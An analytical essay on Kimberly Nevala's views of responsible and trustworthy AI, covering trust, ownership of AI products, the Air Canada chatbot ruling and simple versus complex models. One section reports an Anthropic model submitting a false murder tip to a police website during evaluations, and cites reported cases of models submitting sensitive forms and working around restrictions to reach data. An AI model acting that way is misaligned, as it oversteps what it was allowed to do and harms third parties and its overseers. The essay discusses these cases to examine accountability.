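# Kimberly Nevala on responsible and trustworthy AI

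## Who Kimberly Nevala is and what she means by responsible AI

Kimberly Nevala is a strategic advisor at SAS, an American company that sells software for analysing data and building AI systems, and the host of the podcast *Pondering AI*. She writes and speaks mostly for managers who decide whether and how their organisations use AI. Her subject is responsible AI, which means that people weigh AI's effects on others when they choose, build and use it, and are accountable for it.

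She came to the subject through data. Before SAS she was a principal consultant at Baseline Consulting Group, which specialised in business and data strategy, according to the trade publication DBTA. At SAS she has advised customers on analytics, organisational change and data governance, the work of deciding what an organisation's data mean, who may use them and whether they are good enough for a given purpose. Her e-books and white papers include *Sustainable Data Governance* and *Rationalizing Risk in AI*.

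Nevala expresses most of her views on AI in her columns and on the Pondering AI podcast. DBTA's archive holds 28 of her columns, from December 2019 to September 2026. By November 2026 the Pondering AI site credited her with 107 episodes; recent ones deal with legal AI, disability, banking and the football club LAFC. SAS presents the podcast as "candid conversations with experts from across the AI ecosystem" about AI's effects at work, at home and in society. Nevala mostly asks the questions, and her guests often hold views that she doesn't, so listeners have to look for her own views in her introductions, replies and the way she frames a question.

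### Questions from data governance

A story from her December 2024 column is typical of how she thinks. She sat in a plane at the gate for close to two hours while the airline's app showed an on-time departure. The crew explained that the airline counted a flight as departed when its door closed. The record was accurate by that definition but useless to anyone who wanted to know whether the plane had left.

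Data governance routinely deals with this kind of gap, and Nevala looks for it in AI too. In her March 2026 column, *Governing Perception*, she asks whether a dataset is relevant to the problem at hand, under what conditions, and whether it includes all the groups of people it should. She asks similar questions about AI models, which are programs that have learned patterns from data and use them to produce outputs such as scores, forecasts or text. She wants to know whether users treat a prediction as truth, as one possible outcome or as something to think about, and whether they have grounds for that level of confidence.

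Nevala also took from data governance a concern with who makes decisions. AI governance is the set of roles, rules, norms and decision procedures that an organisation uses to direct its use of AI, and Nevala includes unwritten norms. In April 2022 she wrote that every organisation has governance of some kind, and that the behaviour leaders and colleagues model and reward has more influence than formal policy. In February 2023 she called decision rights, meaning who needs to make which decisions, the crux of the matter.

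Her July 2025 column, *Appropriate Reliance*, combines the two concerns. The term comes from AI education, where it means a user's ability to judge when a model's output is accurate or applicable. Nevala uses it to examine how people in an organisation rely on one another. She argues that when decision rights are too tight, staff work around them or play down problems, and that overly loose rights lead to short-term fixes and growing risk. She would ask each group which decisions it believes it should make, which it should not, and which it now has to make despite being uncomfortable with them. She would also ask how often people pass decisions upwards, and whether doing so protects any business need.

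She distrusts standard answers to such questions. In an earlier post for SAS, *Data governance for all. Or is it?*, she starts from the refrain that one size doesn't fit all and notes that two similar companies in the same industry can organise data governance in drastically different ways. She takes a similarly flexible approach to responsible AI.

### A working description

In the podcast's first season, Nevala introduced each episode as part of a quest to ensure that organisations deploy AI "safely, fairly, and justly" (the wording in *Power and Peril of AI with Michael Kanaan*). *Humanity in AI with Renée Cummings* put fairness first, and a May 2021 column used "fairly, safely, and responsibly". By the second season, in *The Case for Humanizing Technology with David Ryan Polgar*, the aim had become an AI-enabled future that "puts humans and the environment first".

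These all describe a goal, but an outsider could not use any of them to tell responsible deployments from irresponsible ones, and Nevala has shown little interest in a definition that would make this possible. In a 2024 conversation with the philosopher Marianna Ganapini on Pondering AI, she recalled how the field's preferred label had moved from "FATE" (fairness, accountability, trust and ethics) to responsible AI and then to trustworthy AI. She was not sure that the name mattered as much as "what we are trying to address with it". She opens her September 2026 column with a similar point. Whether AI is a tool, an environment or a new form of intelligence makes for good dinner conversation, she writes, but none of those answers clarifies the work an organisation has to do to deploy and manage it.

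She offers questions instead. *Governing Perception* ends by reducing governance to the single question of whether an organisation is using the right technique and the right data on the right problem, in a manner that will produce the right business outcomes. That question depends almost entirely on what "right" means, and "business outcomes" is much narrower than "justly". Earlier in the column, though, she asks how a company wants to show up in the world, and for whom, and the answer is supposed to set the standard for what is right.

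A hospital and a retailer can both use her questions, which stay useful when the vocabulary changes. A company that has to say what "fairly" means in its own case may also think harder than one that copies a definition. But nobody can check the result, and two companies can call their AI responsible while meaning incompatible things by it. Her three adverbs also give no guidance when they conflict, as when a safety measure burdens one group of people more than another.

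A stricter definition might help less than one would hope. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), a paper based on discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University, reports no widespread agreement on what "trustworthy AI" means, although policymakers around the world have adopted it as a goal. The paper attributes this to the different worldviews people bring to the term, which technical work alone could not resolve. If that is correct, Nevala is right not to expect much from wording. But people could then also agree on her phrase without agreeing on anything else, and a set of questions will reveal this only if someone writes down the answers and compares them.

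Nevala's use of the term has shifted once. In the first season's introductions, "responsible AI" referred to a quality of the deployment itself. In an October 2025 post for SAS, she uses it for a set of practices, writing that responsible AI "provides governance, structural safeguards and technical protections", including explainability (methods that show how a model reached an output) and oversight. These practices presumably serve the earlier goal, but the earlier wording is more demanding because a company could adopt all of them and still deploy something unjust.

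### Responsible, ethical, trustworthy

Nevala does not keep these words strictly apart. Her January 2021 column, *Ethical Governance Is the Foundation for Ethical AI*, uses "ethical AI" for much of what the podcast calls responsible AI. Distinguishing them is still useful. For example, a bank might use a model to score loan applicants. Whether the bank should judge people this way, with these data, is an ethical question. The model is trustworthy if the people who rely on it have good reason to. Responsibility concerns whether the bank's staff weighed the effects on applicants and can name who answers for a wrong refusal.

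Compliance is also separate. It means meeting the requirements of laws, standards or internal rules, and the bank could do that while failing on all the other counts. Nevala made this distinction briefly in April 2021, when she described responsible AI as coming from a desire to do right and compliance from the need not to do wrong.

### Trust and trustworthiness

She is more exact about trust, which she defined in a March 2026 interview, SAS's *Interpreting AI the literacy we all need*, as "the belief that something or someone will behave or perform as expected". Trustworthiness, for her, is how far that thing or person actually does so, or can. Her example is a nephew who swears that he has brushed his teeth. His uncle believes him. Nevala trusts only that the toothbrush has touched some toothpaste, not necessarily his teeth, so she supervises him more closely. Her trust is lower than the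 uncle's but better calibrated, and that difference determines when the boy brushes his teeth.

On 30 October 2025, Nevala gave an SAS webinar called *Does Trust Matter?* with Chris McClean, who leads digital ethics at the consultancy Avanade. It was advertised with two questions that reflect the same distinction: "Do your customers and employees trust AI? Should they?" A survey can answer the first, and a company can improve the answer with advertising or a friendlier chatbot. The answer to the second depends on how the system performs, how it fails and what the company does about the failures. People can get hurt if they trust a system that doesn't deserve it, or miss out on a useful one because they distrust it.

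*Governing Perception* makes closing this gap the purpose of governance, and sums up the idea as "to govern is to manage perception". The slogan is awkward, since Nevala says in the same column that governance is not public relations. The methods she names are more reassuring: measuring the quality of data, and deliberately adding friction to a user's work so that the user stops to think. A harder problem is that one passage places the gap between what a company perceives and what its customers perceive. If both held the same mistaken belief about a product, their perceptions would match and the product would still fail. Her definition of trustworthiness covers that case because it depends on how a thing actually behaves, and it is the better guide to her position.

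Nevala's October 2025 post draws on SAS's Data and AI Impact Report, which found that decision-makers trust generative AI, the kind that produces text or images on request, three times as much as traditional machine learning. She suggests several reasons, mainly about large language models, which learn from text to produce text and power most chatbots. They converse like people, are easy to use and sound confident, and their responsiveness gives users an illusion of control.

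These reasons are plausible, but the survey figure does not show that the trust is misplaced. The post presents the figure as a warning because traditional machine learning is easier to explain mathematically. But Nevala said five months later that an explainable output can still come from a model that is wrong or unfit for its purpose. Showing that decision-makers trust generative AI too much would require comparing their trust with how well the systems perform the tasks in question. Many respondents also had reservations, with 62% worried about data privacy and 57% about transparency.

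In the post, Nevala first says people shouldn't trust generative AI, then immediately softens this to say that nobody can fully trust the AI itself. "Trust in GenAI comes from the people and guardrails built around it," she writes. By this she means staff who can spot errors, a sensible choice of task, and oversight. The claim makes most sense if people are relying on the whole arrangement, including the model. Taken literally, it goes too far, because some models make fewer mistakes than others under the same supervision.

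### Ganapini's objection

Some academics hold that trust is possible only between full moral agents, beings that can bear moral responsibility, so it is a mistake to talk of trusting AI. Ganapini, a professor at Union College and co-founder of the ethics consultancy Logica.Now, told Nevala that this is too restrictive. She trusts her dog, and feels let down when it does something it shouldn't. She sees a lot of room between a robot vacuum cleaner, which has no agency, and a friend, who has full agency, and she would trust today's AI somewhat more than the vacuum cleaner. She objects to confusing this kind of trust with the trust between friends.

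The objection doesn't defeat Nevala's definition, because the phrase "something or someone" can include a toothbrush. Nevala and Ganapini also have similar views about blame. Nevala insists that people answer for AI. Ganapini says that if the dog bites, the owner is more responsible than the dog, and that when an AI system discriminates, the fault lies with whoever designed and released it.

Nevala and Ganapini differ on what it means to expect something. Ganapini distinguishes predicting what a system will do from believing that it ought to do it. When she says she expects AI not to discriminate, she means that it shouldn't. Nevala's wording only requires that a thing behave as expected. She suggested a similar view when she replied to Ganapini that we should trust a system to work exactly as it was designed, "intentionally or unintentionally", and respond accordingly. On that reading, a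 loan model that reliably turns down qualified women would be trustworthy to anyone who had predicted that it would.

Nevala's idea of trustworthiness is about prediction and calibration, and some bad systems would count as trustworthy under it alone. She plainly doesn't want that result. In the 2026 interview she says that human judgement is needed to determine whether the factors behind a decision are appropriate, "practically, morally or otherwise". So the moral requirement has to come from her other phrase, about safety, fairness and justice.

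### SAS's principles and SAS's interests

SAS publishes six principles for what it calls responsible innovation: human centricity, inclusivity, accountability, transparency, robustness, and privacy and security. They overlap a good deal with Nevala's wording. "Safely" corresponds to robustness, which SAS describes as reliable and safe operation, and to the protection of personal data. "Fairly" corresponds to equity, which SAS places under human centricity. "Justly" has no obvious counterpart. SAS also says responsible innovation requires asking "should we?" as well as "could we?", much as Nevala asks whether customers should trust AI as well as whether they do.

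The wording differs most on accountability. SAS describes it as proactively identifying and mitigating adverse impacts, which a company can do without saying who is responsible if the mitigation fails. Nevala's interest in decision rights addresses that omission.

The principles also help SAS sell software. An article on the company's community site goes through each principle and links some to features of Viya, its data and AI platform, such as transparency to tools for interpreting models and robustness to tools for monitoring how models decline over time. SAS also sells AI governance products and offers training in trustworthy AI, so Nevala works for a company that supplies the guardrails she argues create trust.

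That is a reason to want better evidence for some of her claims than for others. It does not make her wrong, and much of her advice, such as asking staff which decisions they are uncomfortable making, doesn't require buying anything. In an October 2025 post, she says that organisations with central teams for AI ethics and monitoring, about a quarter of the total, get a stronger return on their AI investments. But a well-run company might have both the team and the returns, so the association alone doesn't show that the team produced them.

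Nevala's employer, SAS, presents *Pondering AI*, but its podcasts carry a disclaimer that presenters' opinions are their own and "do not represent the position or the opinion of SAS". Her remarks on the show are therefore hers alone. Her posts on the SAS blog are closer to marketing. The October 2025 post, for example, ends by referring readers to the SAS report whose findings it uses.

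## Human impact and human accountability

Nevala holds people accountable for AI because she thinks only people can be. In the Pondering AI episode *Risk vs. Rights in AI with Dorothea Baur*, her guest, an independent consultant on ethics in technology and finance, said that AI has no agency and that an algorithm will never be ethical. Nevala agreed "wholeheartedly" and added that a system can be called ethical only for the way people use and deploy it.

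### From choices to an owner

Before a system affects anyone, people have decided which problem to work on, which technique and data to use, and what staff will do with the output. At a bank that scores loan applicants, for example, employees chose to predict missed payments, picked the past loans the model would learn from, and set the score below which the bank refuses a loan. A different cut-off would change who is refused, even with the same model.

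In her January 2021 column for DBTA, Nevala argues that people can see an algorithm's results even though its internal logic is often inscrutable. This answers the common excuse that nobody can see inside the model. A bank's staff, for example, can see which applicants they refused even if they can't trace how the model arrived at a score.

Nevala argues that whoever owns a digital product is responsible for the AI in it. She reasons that AI algorithms are parts of digital products, so adding one doesn't change how an organisation allocates ownership. This rule makes it harder for a business team to blame the data scientists who built what the team had asked for. Committees from across the organisation define the principles that each product team must uphold, so the owner doesn't have to work out alone what is acceptable.

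The argument is weakest on how visible results are. A bank never learns which of the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can count only some of its mistakes. Unequal treatment of two groups shows up only if someone records and compares their outcomes, so an owner who is accountable for results has to look for them. Nevala partly allows for this problem when she says that ethical consideration becomes routine only to the extent that staff have incentives to raise concerns.

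Nevala also leaves open what being accountable involves. It might mean explaining what happened, fixing it, compensating the people harmed or losing one's job. A product manager can explain and fix a problem, but compensation will normally come from the company. Her rule works internally as a way for colleagues to know whom to call, but an applicant outside the bank needs to know that the bank itself will respond.

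### People on the receiving end

In her 2021 column, Nevala writes mostly about customers. She tells teams to ask how consumers' expectations might change in a new setting, and she suggests including customers or partners in advisory groups. She discusses employees as people who may see a problem first and, in her July 2025 column, as people who have to make decisions they are uncomfortable with. She mentions society less often, usually when she turns from a company's interests to the future of AI.

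Customers can complain or take their money elsewhere. Baur described someone with fewer options, a person who goes to social services, where officials use AI to predict the likelihood of benefit fraud. That person neither buys nor uses the system, so a developer who lists only the usual stakeholders (workers, salespeople and consumers) will miss them. Baur would involve such people during design, taking particular care to include groups at higher risk of discrimination.

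Nevala had asked why it is so important, and so difficult, to get different kinds of people into the room. Building on Baur's answer, she said that if contexts and sensitivities differ, a company can't assume that one system or algorithm will serve everybody. Baur agreed and gave a technical reason: a model trained on data from one setting can be inaccurate and discriminatory in another.

Affected people should be involved early because they can tell designers things that the data leave out, such as why an honest claimant's income might jump from month to month. But Nevala's advisory groups only advise. Unless someone also gives claimants a say in the decision, they could explain exactly why a fraud score is unfair and the agency could still use it.

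In September 2022, Nevala wrote another DBTA column, *Addressing Information Imbalances*, which opens with the "profound" gap in knowledge between the providers of AI systems and their often unwitting subjects. She warns that public misperceptions can enable companies to deploy invasive or unsound applications, even if nobody intends it. She sees closing such gaps as a core purpose of data governance, and asks organisations to state the motive, method and intended use of every policy, role or data product they create.

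The motive covers the problem, whom it matters to and what should happen in the real world as a result. For an algorithm, the method includes the technique, the data inputs, the situations in which it applies and those in which errors are likely. The intended use specifies whether people should treat an output as something to consider, as something that deserves special weight or as an instruction. A caseworker in the benefits office who takes a fraud score as a prompt to look at a file will treat a claimant very differently from one who takes it as an order to stop payment.

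However, the remedy suits the caseworker much better than the claimant. Nevala starts with the public's ignorance of AI, moves to documents that help one group of employees understand another, and returns to the public only at the end. The same three statements should probably go to claimants too, in plain language. Even then, a claimant who understands the method may have no way to contest the score, which would make the explanation less useful.

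### Describing machines as people

By 2024 Nevala saw ordinary speech as part of the problem. In *The Language of AI Governance*, also for DBTA, she writes that makers of AI systems "ruthlessly" exploit the human tendency to anthropomorphise, or describe things as if they were people. The makers give the systems human names, and people say that the systems hallucinate and ideate, and call them colleagues, companions and decision makers. Nevala wants teams to avoid all such language when they define the outcomes they expect or the errors they will accept.

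Her replacements change the question a team has to answer. She says a team can't usefully ask whether it matters that a chatbot "hallucinates" until it specifies its tolerance for erroneous outputs or logical inconsistencies. With an image generator, she would ask how much potential copyright infringement the company will accept. She would also call what a system produces an "output" instead of a "reply", which she thinks makes a team more objective. She was less strict in the January 2021 column, where she said that algorithms make mistakes and can be unpredictable, and added, "In this respect, AI is human too."

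In her 2024 column, Nevala worries mainly that loose words lead to poor decisions. Other writers connect this kind of language to accountability more directly. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) warns that the phrase "AI makes a decision" blurs the difference between a system generating an output and people or institutions deciding to use it. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Emily Bender and Nanna Inie (2026) object even to "ChatGPT helps the students", because it presents the software as being in control and obscures the people who build and use it.

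The evidence in these two articles is mostly about trust. According to Brookings, realistic voices, named personas and expressive chat can cause people to see a system as more human and trust it more. Those are design features, which Nevala's rewordings don't change. Bender and Inie mention more relevant research, on wording, in which people associated higher competence with "artificial intelligence" than with labels such as "decision support systems". Neither article reports an experiment in which a change of wording shifted blame from people to a machine, so their case about blame rests on argument.

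Nevala's own rewording, "the output was wrong," also has a gap, because it doesn't name anyone, and neither does "the chatbot lied." Brookings gives better advice for accountability. It recommends naming the actors, for example by saying that a particular contractor deploys a face-matching algorithm, trained by a particular developer, under defined thresholds. Nevala's ownership rule would identify whom to name, but she doesn't apply it in her column on language.

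Oddly, Nevala is willing to reserve human-friendly analogies for marketing and public relations, provided that people use them responsibly. Customers learn about products largely from marketing. If misperceptions are as harmful as she suggested in 2022, a company that says "output" in its meetings but still advertises "your new colleague" has fixed only the less important part of the problem.

### A refund and a false murder tip

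A Canadian small-claims case shows how the ownership rule works when a company resists it. In November 2022, on the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its reply, customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time. The airline refused because its policy, stated on a page linked from the chatbot's reply, didn't allow claims after travel.

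In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

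This is very close to Nevala's view that an algorithm belongs to the product around it. The decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used any AI, as the law firm McMillan noted in *A Word of Caution*, so the case is less informative about AI than its fame suggests. That hardly matters for the ownership rule, because Rivers saw no difference between a chatbot and a static page. Under his ruling, Moffatt had to show more than ownership, including that Air Canada had been careless and that relying on the chatbot was reasonable. Nevala's rule identifies who must answer for a mistake even when the company was careful, but it doesn't settle whether that company owes anyone money.

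The ruling also shows that disclosure has limits. The correct policy was one click away, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found it. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. A company that carefully states a chatbot's intended use, as Nevala recommends, might be tempted to make the same argument, but stating a system's limits doesn't relieve the owner of the duty to correct it.

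The second case is harder because nobody asked the AI to do what it did. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to generate example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then perform them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

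Although no employee chose to send the police a false tip, people did choose to let a model act on real websites, to select the pages at random, and to have the model carry out the tasks as well as invent them. The human-choices argument still holds if responsibility covers the risks people take as well as the results they intend. Baur had made this point more broadly on the podcast: "What we set in motion is part of our ethical responsibility." Nevala's 2021 column is compatible with that view, since she expected unpredictable mistakes and never treated them as an excuse.

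Her account of choosing a "manner of use" needs more work, though. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists several kinds of unintended action, including submitting sensitive forms and working around restrictions to reach data, and describes the real-world impact as minimal. According to a Korean-language summary on the PyTorchKR forum (2026), Anthropic believes that clearer limits on targets, permitted actions and network access might have prevented some of the failures. It also says that ambiguous tasks come up daily in ordinary use. A team can't list in advance every step such a system might take, so it has to restrict what the system can reach. Anthropic did so afterwards by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring.

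The tip also gives reason to question her confidence that results are visible, because it sat in the site's records for 81 days before the police heard of it. She wrote the ownership rule for products on their way to market, and it doesn't cover who owns an internal run that reaches a stranger's website. The natural extension is that the owner is whoever authorised the run and its internet access. An organisation would need to decide that beforehand.

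Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Nevala would presumably dislike the word. It helps engineers predict what Claude will do next time, which "erroneous output" would not, but it leaves out who gave Claude access.

### Models bought from someone else

Most companies will use AI that they didn't build and can't inspect. Nevala raised this with Baur, suggesting that all businesses are now arguably technology companies and asking what extra diligence that requires. Baur compared it to product safety, where a manufacturer is liable if a machine fails when used correctly. The EU's AI Act was still in preparation, and as she understood it, most duties would fall on the original provider. Critics feared that buyers would then avoid responsibility by saying they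 were only using what they had been sold. But she wondered how much a small business could reasonably know about how a black-box system works.

Nevala replied on Pondering AI that there might be many more conversations about the supply chain for AI-enabled products, but she didn't say how to divide responsibility along it. Her ownership rule answers part of that question, since it makes a company that puts a bought model into its own product answerable to the people who use that product. By that rule, Air Canada was answerable to Moffatt, even if a supplier provided the software.

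The rule doesn't cover how to divide responsibility between supplier and buyer. Her premise about human choices suggests dividing it by who controlled what. The supplier chose the training data and built the safeguards. The buyer picked the task, gave customers access to the model and decided whether they could reach a human employee. A buyer who can't inspect the model's internals can still run tests on its own cases, compare results across groups and stop using the model. If the supplier changes the model without notice, the old tests may no longer apply, and a small firm can do little except negotiate for advance warning or buy elsewhere.

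The 2022 column is more useful here than Nevala's comments on supply chains. A buyer could reasonably ask a supplier the column's questions about method: which technique and data the model uses, which situations it covers and where errors are likely. If the supplier won't answer, the buyer has a reason not to use the model for decisions about loans or benefits. If a company buys the model anyway, the ownership rule applies to that choice too.

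### Responsible AI as good business

Nevala also presents responsible innovation as an economic imperative. The main figures behind this claim come from the survey she drew on in her October 2025 post. SAS commissioned the survey from the research firm IDC. SAS's *Data and AI Impact Report* (2025) covers 2,375 IT professionals and business managers worldwide, with a focus on banking, insurance, life sciences and government. IDC scored their organisations from 0 to 5 on an index of trustworthy AI and used a second index for the business value of AI.

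In the headline result, the organisations that invested most in trustworthy AI, called "leaders", were 1.6 times more likely than the rest to report that their AI projects had at least doubled their return on investment. SAS's press release says they were "60% more likely to double ROI", omitting that the organisations reported this themselves. The ratio alone doesn't show whether this was, for example, 16% of leaders against 10% of the others or 80% against 50%, which a manager deciding how much to spend would want to know.

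The IDC survey's findings may be unreliable because respondents described both their organisation's practices and its results, and an enthusiastic manager could inflate both. IDC also found that organisations with more mature AI adoption invest more in responsible AI, so experience with AI alone might explain their better returns. The trustworthiness index measures investment in governance, explainability and similar practices, many of which SAS sells products for. It doesn't measure whether the systems treated anybody fairly.

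The country scores give the claim some support. Across the 23 countries and regions in the SAS report, trustworthiness and self-reported impact have a moderate correlation of about 0.5. But Canada, with one of the highest trustworthiness scores (3.52), has a lower impact score (3.01) than South Africa (3.24), which scores only 2.72 for trustworthiness. Few managers treat responsible AI as imperative. Only 2% of respondents put developing an AI governance framework among their top three priorities. This evidence is consistent with responsible AI paying off in many companies, but it is too weak to show that it made them more profitable.

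As an academic, Baur would have refused even to discuss a business case for ethics. To her own surprise, she now makes one, because business leaders want business logic. She argues that valuable technology employees may leave a company they think lacks integrity, and that shareholders increasingly ask about AI. Nevala responded that discussions of ethics should start with meaningful business objectives, "fiscal and otherwise", and later added that "you always have to find what motivates people and go there".

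That advice is sound for getting a manager's attention but less reliable as a guide to what the manager should do. Suppose a fraud model saves a benefits agency far more than it costs to settle complaints from the people it wrongly flags. These people are few, they have no other agency to turn to, and neither staff nor voters hear much about them. The agency then has a financial reason to keep the model, even though it harms the unwitting subjects Nevala worried about in 2022.

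Nevala saw the difficulty herself. She told Baur that many organisations were adapting their risk management to responsible AI and asked whether the focus on risk might miss a broader consideration of rights, "or maybe better stated, values". She said she wasn't sure she had an opinion on the trend yet, though she thought risk management had a place. Baur replied that people who think only in terms of risk act when they or someone they care about stands to lose, whereas certain rights must be considered whatever the risk score. On Baur's view, the agency has to consider the claimants' rights before it calculates the savings. Nevala's promise of AI deployed "justly" seems to require the same, but her business case gives the agency no reason to do it.

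## Deciding whether and where to use AI

Nevala wants organisations to argue against an AI system before they adopt it. In *With AI and Data Solutions, Ask Why But Also*, published in DBTA in September 2021, she accepted the popular business advice to start with "why" and added a second question, "Why not?" She wrote that people sincerely defend what they have created. A system that handles thousands of cases can also repeat a small error thousands of times. She therefore wanted the creators of AI to become "their own worst critics", judging their work carefully enough to show where it needs improving.

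### Four groups of doubts

Her doubts concern the application, the people who will use it, the data and the model. For example, suppose a broadband company wants a chatbot to answer questions about bills, faults and refunds. The chatbot would use a large language model that the company has adapted with transcripts of old customer chats.

Nevala asks why the application might be a bad idea, miss its intended outcome, be poorly received or fail to safeguard human dignity and liberties. The broadband company wants its chatbot to shorten phone queues, but a customer who gets a useless answer will phone anyway, and one who is about to lose their connection over an unpaid bill may find no way to reach a person. Nevala also asks why people might not use the system as intended, fit the expected profile, want it at all or trust the company's motives. Someone whose broadband is down may be unable to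 open the chat, and someone trying to cancel may suspect that the chatbot is there to wear them down.

The data may misrepresent the present, reflect something the company wants to change, or come from a context too different from the new use. Old transcripts contain last year's prices. If staff marked a chat "resolved" whenever the customer left, the chats that look successful include those where customers gave up. And if staff mostly gave refunds to customers who complained loudly, the chatbot could do the same.

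Nevala asks whether the model might get cause and effect wrong, pursue something its designers didn't intend, prove unsustainable or lead to a conclusion the company can't defend. A chatbot tuned to end conversations without human help could score well by frustrating people. The company would also have to stand behind what the chatbot tells customers about refunds, as Air Canada discovered. The question about cause and effect fits a chatbot less well than a model that predicts which customers will leave, and Nevala was writing more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

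Most of these problems would occur to an experienced call-centre worker, so the questions are easy to ask and don't require anyone to understand the model's internals. But Nevala doesn't rank the problems by seriousness. The company can correct old prices in an afternoon, whereas customers being unable to reach anyone before a disconnection is a reason to redesign the service or drop the idea.

### Who should ask, and when

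In her April 2024 column for DBTA, *The Language of AI Governance*, Nevala returned to the question because she thought teams were neglecting it. She recommends giving "Why not?" as much time as "Why?" and suggests that a team may need to ask "Why not?" first or have separate teams argue the two sides.

These suggestions address a weakness in the 2021 column, where Nevala called creators protective of their work and then relied on them to criticise it. A separate team has less to defend, but it may also know less about the product, and the project's sponsors can ignore it. Asking "Why not?" first also helps because, as Nevala observes, teams often discuss objections only in relation to the benefits they have already agreed on. Once the broadband company has settled on shorter queues as the goal, its staff will probably discuss whether the chatbot shortens them and may never get to disconnections.

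She also suggests a rough test for leaders, comparing how long they discuss capabilities and value with how long they discuss limitations, risks and harms. She expects capabilities and value to take up far more time. Time is a crude measure, though, because leaders who don't know that a language model can generate a false refund policy could discuss risk for an hour and miss that one. Nevala recognises that assessing risk takes knowledge, and suspects that AI regulations assume people already have the literacy to do it. In January 2021 she had already recommended, also in DBTA, that business staff learn basic AI concepts, technical staff learn basic business concepts, and everyone learn to ask better questions.

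### Starting with the problem and naming the technique

Questions like "Can we use AI to solve this problem?" are "nonsensical" for practical governance, according to Nevala, because AI covers everything from decades-old statistics to the newest chatbots, and these fail in different ways. She would instead name the technique under consideration, though she admits this is more cumbersome.

The broadband company could build at least three things that its managers would call an AI chatbot. A language model could write a new answer to each question. A search tool could find and display the relevant page of the company's policy. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, could match each question to one of fifty answers that staff had written. The classifier might pick the wrong answer, but it couldn't make up a refund policy. A committee that approved "AI for customer service" would have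 approved all three without comparing their risks.

Nevala still holds this view. In Pondering AI's *Critical Planning with Ron Schmelzer and Kathleen Walch*, she said that "the royal AI" means many things to different people. In another episode, she told Gretchen Stewart, a principal engineer at Intel, that people now say "AI" for generative AI the way they say "Kleenex" for tissues. Stewart said that customers who ask for AI usually have a large language model in mind but often need fraud detection or a forecast.

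Organisations need to understand the problem before choosing a technique. Nevala asked Stewart whether they understand a business process in enough detail to judge if they should automate it, support the people doing it or leave it alone, and whether they have the data for any of these. Employees will describe their work as a series of steps, she said, then remember exceptions when questioned further, because they handle them without thinking. One such exception can make a system fail even when people have worked hard on it. At the broadband company, an employee might routinely waive a late fee for customers who have just come out of hospital, and no policy document would mention it.

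Bryan Harris, chief technology officer of Nevala's employer, SAS, also argues in Techzine's *SAS CTO Bryan Harris* that organisations should start with the problem, not the technology. SAS has reason to favour this advice, since it was selling software for building and managing models long before generative AI became popular. Its chief executive, Jim Goodnight, said in ITPro's *SAS rejects generative AI hype in favor of data fundamentals* (2025) that companies were wasting a lot of money on generative AI.

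### Simple models in medicine

Nevala's example of a good simple technique is logistic regression, which she says sometimes outperforms a deep-learning model in medical diagnosis. Logistic regression multiplies each factor, such as age or blood pressure, by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total, z, into a probability using the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A doctor can read each weight and see what raised a patient's score. A deep-learning model passes the data through many layers of calculation, so nobody can trace a score back to individual factors in the same way.

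Medical researchers have compared the two many times, and some results support her. *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models for Early Prediction of Major Cardiovascular Events* (2025) pooled studies of patients who had already had a heart attack. It compared models using the C-index, which measures how often a model gives the higher risk to the patient who fares worse (0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect). Complex models, including deep learning, did very well on the data used to train them, but on validation data they scored 0.76, while logistic regression scored 0.80. The researchers think this is because medical datasets are often small and mostly consist of simple, structured measurements, so a complex model can pick up accidental patterns that don't recur in other patients.

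That study was about predicting later illness, but Nevala wrote about diagnosis. *Development and temporal prospective validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) is closer to diagnosis because its researchers tried to identify depressive symptoms in people with a flare-up of chronic lung disease. None of the more advanced methods they tested clearly beat logistic regression.

Other comparisons are less favourable to simple models. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (2025) covers models that predict when reopening a stroke patient's blocked artery won't help. On a scale similar to the C-index, regression models averaged 0.83, while machine-learning and deep-learning models averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.65 to 0.98. Given that range, a hospital that preferred regression by default could miss an excellent complex model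 or avoid a poor one. The type of data matters as well. *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies* (2026), a review of heart damage from cancer drugs, describes neural networks, the models behind deep learning, as better suited to images and heart traces. It also reports that, in one case, a neural network outperformed logistic regression on breast cancer patients, by 0.66 to 0.60.

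The quality of a study may affect whether machine learning appears to outperform regression. According to *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction after percutaneous coronary intervention*, an earlier review by Christodoulou and colleagues found no difference between the two in studies with a low risk of bias, but an advantage for machine learning in studies with a high risk of bias.

Nevala claimed only that a simpler model sometimes performs better, and the evidence supports this. It also supports her recommendation that teams should have to name a technique instead of asking for "AI", which is likely to get them whatever is fashionable. Once they have named a technique, they can test it against a simpler one on their own data.

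### Waiting for perfection

Nevala is equally critical of organisations that hold out for a system that never errs. Her talk *Rationalizing risk in AI and ML*, at the 2018 Strata data conference in New York, started from the premise that people often expect AI to be infallible, which can derail a project or prevent it from starting. In her view, given what AI might do, "waiting for perfection is not an option". The web page for SAS's e-book *Rationalizing Risk in AI* makes the same pitch, that organisations will miss out if they wait.

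The talk and the e-book both promise three ways of looking at risk. These are probably the three questions in O'Reilly's summary of a presentation by Nevala: what specific errors could occur and what would result, what bias will affect how people want to use the system, and how much risk the organisation will tolerate. By "bias" she seems to mean people's leanings towards or against the system, such as an employee's readiness to believe whatever is on the screen.

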